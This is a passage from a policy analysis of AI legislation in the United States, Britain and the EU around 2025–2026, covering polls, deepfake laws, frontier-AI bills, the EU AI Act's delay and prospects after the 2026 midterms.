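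The closest poll on the idea is from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence. In October 2025 it reported that 64% of US adults thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. That figure combines people who want a permanent ban with people who would accept superintelligence after enough testing. The poll also doesn't show how many would support the rest of the bill, especially the pause.

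Neither bill had become law by early December, and both will lapse on January 3, 2027, unless Congress passes them first. In November Casar said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress. Trahan, who thought the original FRONTIER Act was the most that was possible in a Republican Congress, is preparing a stronger version. It would give independent evaluators access inside the largest AI companies, require reports of near misses, and let the government pause a model if its developer failed to deal with a catastrophic risk.

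### Present harms and catastrophic risk

US states pass a lot of AI laws, but few of them concern frontier models. MultiState, a company that tracks state legislation, counted 635 AI bills in 2024, of which 99 (about 16%) became law, and 1,208 in 2025, of which 145 (about 12%) did. Many of these laws only set up a study committee or regulate how state agencies use AI. The Future of Privacy Forum, a research group, counted only the bills that could directly affect private companies, and found that about 20 of 210 became law in 2025.

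A success rate for bills on catastrophic risk would mean very little. Of the four best-known frontier AI bills that reached a governor (SB 1047, SB 53, RAISE and SB 315), three became law. That 75% leaves out every bill that failed before reaching a governor, so it is more informative to count the states that have passed such laws.

| Kind of law | States that have passed one | Federal law |
|---|---|---|
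| Against sexual or political deepfakes | At least 47 by the end of 2025 | Take It Down Act (2025) |
| Broad duties to prevent discrimination by AI | Colorado (2024) | None |
| Catastrophic risk from frontier AI | California (2025), New York (2025), Illinois (2026) | None |

Congress has mostly not restricted AI. The main exception is the Take It Down Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish sexual deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) of real people without their consent, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a complaint. The House passed it by 409 votes to 2.

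Newsom also treated bills on present harms differently from bills on catastrophic ones. In the month before he vetoed SB 1047, he signed 17 bills on generative AI, several about deepfakes. But this distinction doesn't fully explain which bills succeed, because bills against discrimination, a present harm, have also done badly. Colorado's legislature postponed its law before it took effect, and the governor of Virginia vetoed a similar bill in March 2025.

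Organized opposition explains the pattern better. Nobody lobbies for people who make fake nude pictures of their classmates. But a law against biased AI in hiring, lending and housing creates paperwork for thousands of employers, banks and landlords, who have trade associations to lobby for them. Frontier laws fall in between. They bind only a few companies, but those companies are rich and some object strongly.

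A bill's chances also depend on how much it demands, even when it protects children. In October 2025 Newsom signed a law requiring companies that offer companion chatbots, which people talk to as friends or partners, to have procedures for users who mention suicide. He vetoed a stricter bill, which would have kept such chatbots from minors unless the company could rule out certain harms, because he thought it might amount to a ban. Polls about protecting children from AI can't show which of these bills voters prefer, so a governor who signs the milder one can claim to have done what they asked.

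### Britain's missing bill

The Labour Party's 2024 election manifesto promised binding regulation of the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. Labour won, and the King's Speech that July said the government would seek to establish appropriate legislation, but it did not include an AI bill in the parliamentary program.

Ministers then repeatedly delayed the British AI bill. The Guardian's *UK delays plans to regulate AI as ministers seek to align with Trump administration* (2025) reported in February that they worried the bill might make Britain less attractive to AI companies. By June they were planning a larger bill that would also cover copyright, which meant waiting at least another year. Musicians, writers and publishers were already in dispute with technology companies over copyright, so adding it made the bill harder to agree on.

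The public wanted more than the manifesto had promised. In a January 2025 YouGov poll for ControlAI, 87% of British adults supported a law requiring developers to prove their systems were safe before release, according to TIME's *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does* (2025). However, ControlAI campaigns for such laws, and hardly anyone would tell a pollster that they want unsafe systems released. No developer knows how to prove that a frontier model is safe, so a law that literally required proof would stop all new releases.

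Labour had a huge majority in the Commons and faced no filibuster or veto, so the government could almost certainly have passed a modest bill on frontier AI if it had wanted to. Ministers most likely thought the economic and diplomatic harm from a bill would outweigh the political harm from waiting. Few voters would have punished them for the delay. In the meantime, Parliament did legislate against a present harm through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which made it a crime to create sexual deepfakes of adults without their consent.

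A British parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill in September 2026. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Andy Burnham, who was prime minister by then or soon afterward, has indicated that international principles should come first. In a speech on November 30, *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. He proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks, which Britain will promote when it leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. He will also chair a new cabinet committee on AI.

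There is a reasonable case for negotiating a G20 compact before passing a British law, because the compact might control how American and Chinese companies train their models, which a British law can't. But the G20 includes the United States, China and Russia, and usually works by consensus, so the compact could take years or end up with very weak wording. Britain could also pass a reporting law while it negotiates, just as California passed one without waiting for Congress.

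Burnham's speech suggests that AI has become a higher priority for the government, since prime ministers rarely chair cabinet committees on subjects they consider minor. But the government has not yet produced a bill. Voters who want one are in roughly the same position as in July 2024, because the government says it takes the problem seriously but gives no date for legislation.

### The EU's law and its delay

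The EU passed a general AI law before most of its voters had thought about one. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the European Parliament approved it in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46. It took effect that August. In a 2017 survey by Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion poll, 88% of respondents agreed that robots and AI need careful management. That view is compatible with almost any AI law, or with none, so the Commission couldn't use it to decide what the law should contain.

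Officials supplied the details, and their original draft dealt mostly with present harms. It banned a few uses, such as government "social scoring" of citizens, and set strict requirements for "high-risk" systems used in areas like hiring, lending, schools and policing. After ChatGPT's release drew attention to general-purpose models, lawmakers added rules for them during the negotiations. France, Germany and Italy resisted these rules in late 2023, partly to protect European start-ups such as France's Mistral, but accepted a compromise. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, including loss of control, and report serious incidents.

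The public therefore had little influence on the timing of the law, but ChatGPT, which also alarmed the public, influenced its contents a good deal. It helped that the Commission's bill was already under negotiation when ChatGPT drew attention to AI. Legislators in Britain and the United States would have had to start from nothing.

The EU then delayed its timetable. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to EU digital laws, and the part on AI took effect on July 27, 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), it postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027, and for some systems to August 2, 2028. The first of these duties had been due to start on August 2, 2026, six days after the amendment took effect.

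The Commission argued that companies could not comply because the technical standards explaining how to do so were not ready. That was true, and enforcing duties nobody can interpret would be unfair. But more than 40 European firms, including Airbus and the chip-equipment maker ASML, had also called for a two-year pause in July 2025. Few voters are likely to have had an opinion on technical standards, so this looks like an example of Culpepper's quiet politics.

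The amendment took about eight months from proposal to law, compared with more than three years for the original Act. EU law is usually slow to change, but the August deadline put pressure on lawmakers to agree, because otherwise the duties would have applied whether or not anyone was ready.

The same amendment added a ban on AI "nudification" apps, which make nude pictures of real people without their consent, and on AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The ban began to apply on December 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The Commission's proposal did not include the ban. Lawmakers added it in negotiations that followed an international outcry in January 2026 over sexual images people had made with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI.

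This case comes about as close as any to public anger turning directly into law. The harm was visible, the victims were sympathetic, a suitable bill was already in progress, and no respectable industry defended the apps. Europeans got the ban within a year of the scandal, but they will wait at least 16 months longer than planned for protection against unfair hiring software, which probably affects more people.

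The delay also shows that legislators don't always deal with present harms first. The EU postponed duties meant to prevent biased decisions but kept its rules on systemic risk, which the Commission gained the power to enforce in August 2026. As in the American states, the question of who would have to comply helps explain this choice. The high-risk duties affect businesses in every member state, while the systemic-risk rules cover a small number of developers, most of them American.

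### After the midterms

American law on frontier AI did not change in the month after the November 2026 elections. The new Congress doesn't meet until January 3, 2027, so the only evidence that AI has become a higher priority is plans and predictions.

The most optimistic prediction came from Hashim the morning after the vote. He expected Congress to pass a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act in the first few months of 2027, with mandatory testing, government approval of the most powerful models, and less preemption of state laws. He thought Democrats would have less need to compromise, Republicans would be more willing to defy Trump after such a defeat, and AI companies would soften their opposition to avoid upsetting the new majority. He even thought strict liability was possible, which would make developers pay for harm caused by their models whether or not they had been careless.

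Each of these steps is plausible, but Hashim's argument depends on nearly all of them happening quickly. A bill requiring government approval would go well beyond anything the American states have enacted, and the stricter state bills all lost their strongest provisions or were vetoed. Democrats also have to agree among themselves first. Two days later, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) warned in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* that the party had won with many types of candidate and little consensus on AI. They also argued that voters in 2028 will judge Democrats by whether AI policy has improved their daily lives. This would favor bills on electricity prices, jobs and chatbots over bills on catastrophic risk.

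Companies are preparing for investigations. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, predicted that AI would top the new Congress's agenda in January, with hearings, document requests and subpoenas, which are legally binding demands for evidence. It expected questions about chip exports, military use of AI, cyberattacks, and how developers test their models before release. Law firms that sell help with investigations have a reason to make them sound imminent, but Morrison Foerster's *What a Democratic Congress Means for Oversight in 2027* (2026), also from a law firm, predicts a smaller role for AI. It expects four issues to drive the investigations: affordability, federal power and civil liberties, alleged corruption, and national security. It expects AI and data centers to come up often, but mostly as part of these issues.

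Democrats' statements so far fit the second account better. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks what lawmakers say about the technology investigations they plan. On November 23 Jeffries, who is set to become speaker of the House, promised a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging" investigation of the chipmaker Nvidia and the Commerce Department. He was concerned about business misconduct and abuse of power, not whether AI models are safe. The tracker has no equivalent for earlier Congresses, so it can't show how much interest has grown.

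Hearings are also far easier to hold than laws are to pass. The majority can issue subpoenas without Republican votes or the president's signature, so investigations that touch on AI are very likely in 2027. A hearing could still help a bill advance if, for example, a company admitted under oath that it had hidden a serious incident.

To become law, a bill needs Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Hashim thought the defeat might lead Trump to change advisers and sign something he would have rejected a year earlier, though he acknowledged that nothing about Trump is certain. To override a veto, 56 Democratic senators would need 11 Republicans to join them, instead of the four they need to end a filibuster. Even with 261 House seats, the most Hashim considered possible, Democrats would need another 29 votes there. A bill with that much Republican support would probably look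 more like the original FRONTIER Act than the bill Trahan is now writing.
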